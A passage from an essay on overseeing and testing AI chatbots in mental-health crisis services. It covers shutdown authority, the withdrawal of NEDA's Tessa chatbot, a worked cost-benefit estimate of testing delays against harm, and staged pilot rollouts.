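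A service needs someone on duty at all hours with the authority to switch the system off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how health organizations monitor and retire models in practice, so services will have few examples to copy. They also need another way to help people if they switch it off. The National Eating Disorders Association had already announced the end of its helpline when it took down its chatbot, Tessa.

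### Would all this testing cost lives?

Testing a useful system for a year delays help for people in crisis, many of whom get none. But without testing, a harmful system may stay in use for years.

Suppose that a system would prevent 20 suicide attempts a month if it works and cause 20 a month if it is harmful, and that without testing it would run for three years. Delaying its use for six months of tests would allow 120 attempts that it could have prevented if it works, but would avoid 720 attempts if it is harmful. Testing first is the better choice if the chance of harm is above one in seven. This assumes that the tests would detect the harm, which a small trial might not do.

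Some people can also start using the system before all the tests are finished. A pilot can begin with people who would otherwise get no answer, such as texters who have already waited an hour. A staggered rollout gives some centers the system immediately, and few services could train all their staff at once. Small changes that are easy to reverse, such as a clearer link to a crisis line, do not need a trial with 13,000 people.

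General-purpose chatbots are already in use, but their makers can still test each new version before releasing it.

The objection that testing delays help is weakest when software would replace counselors who already answer calls. Their callers have help now, so a delay does not harm them, and the developer should first show that these callers would do at least as well without a counselor.
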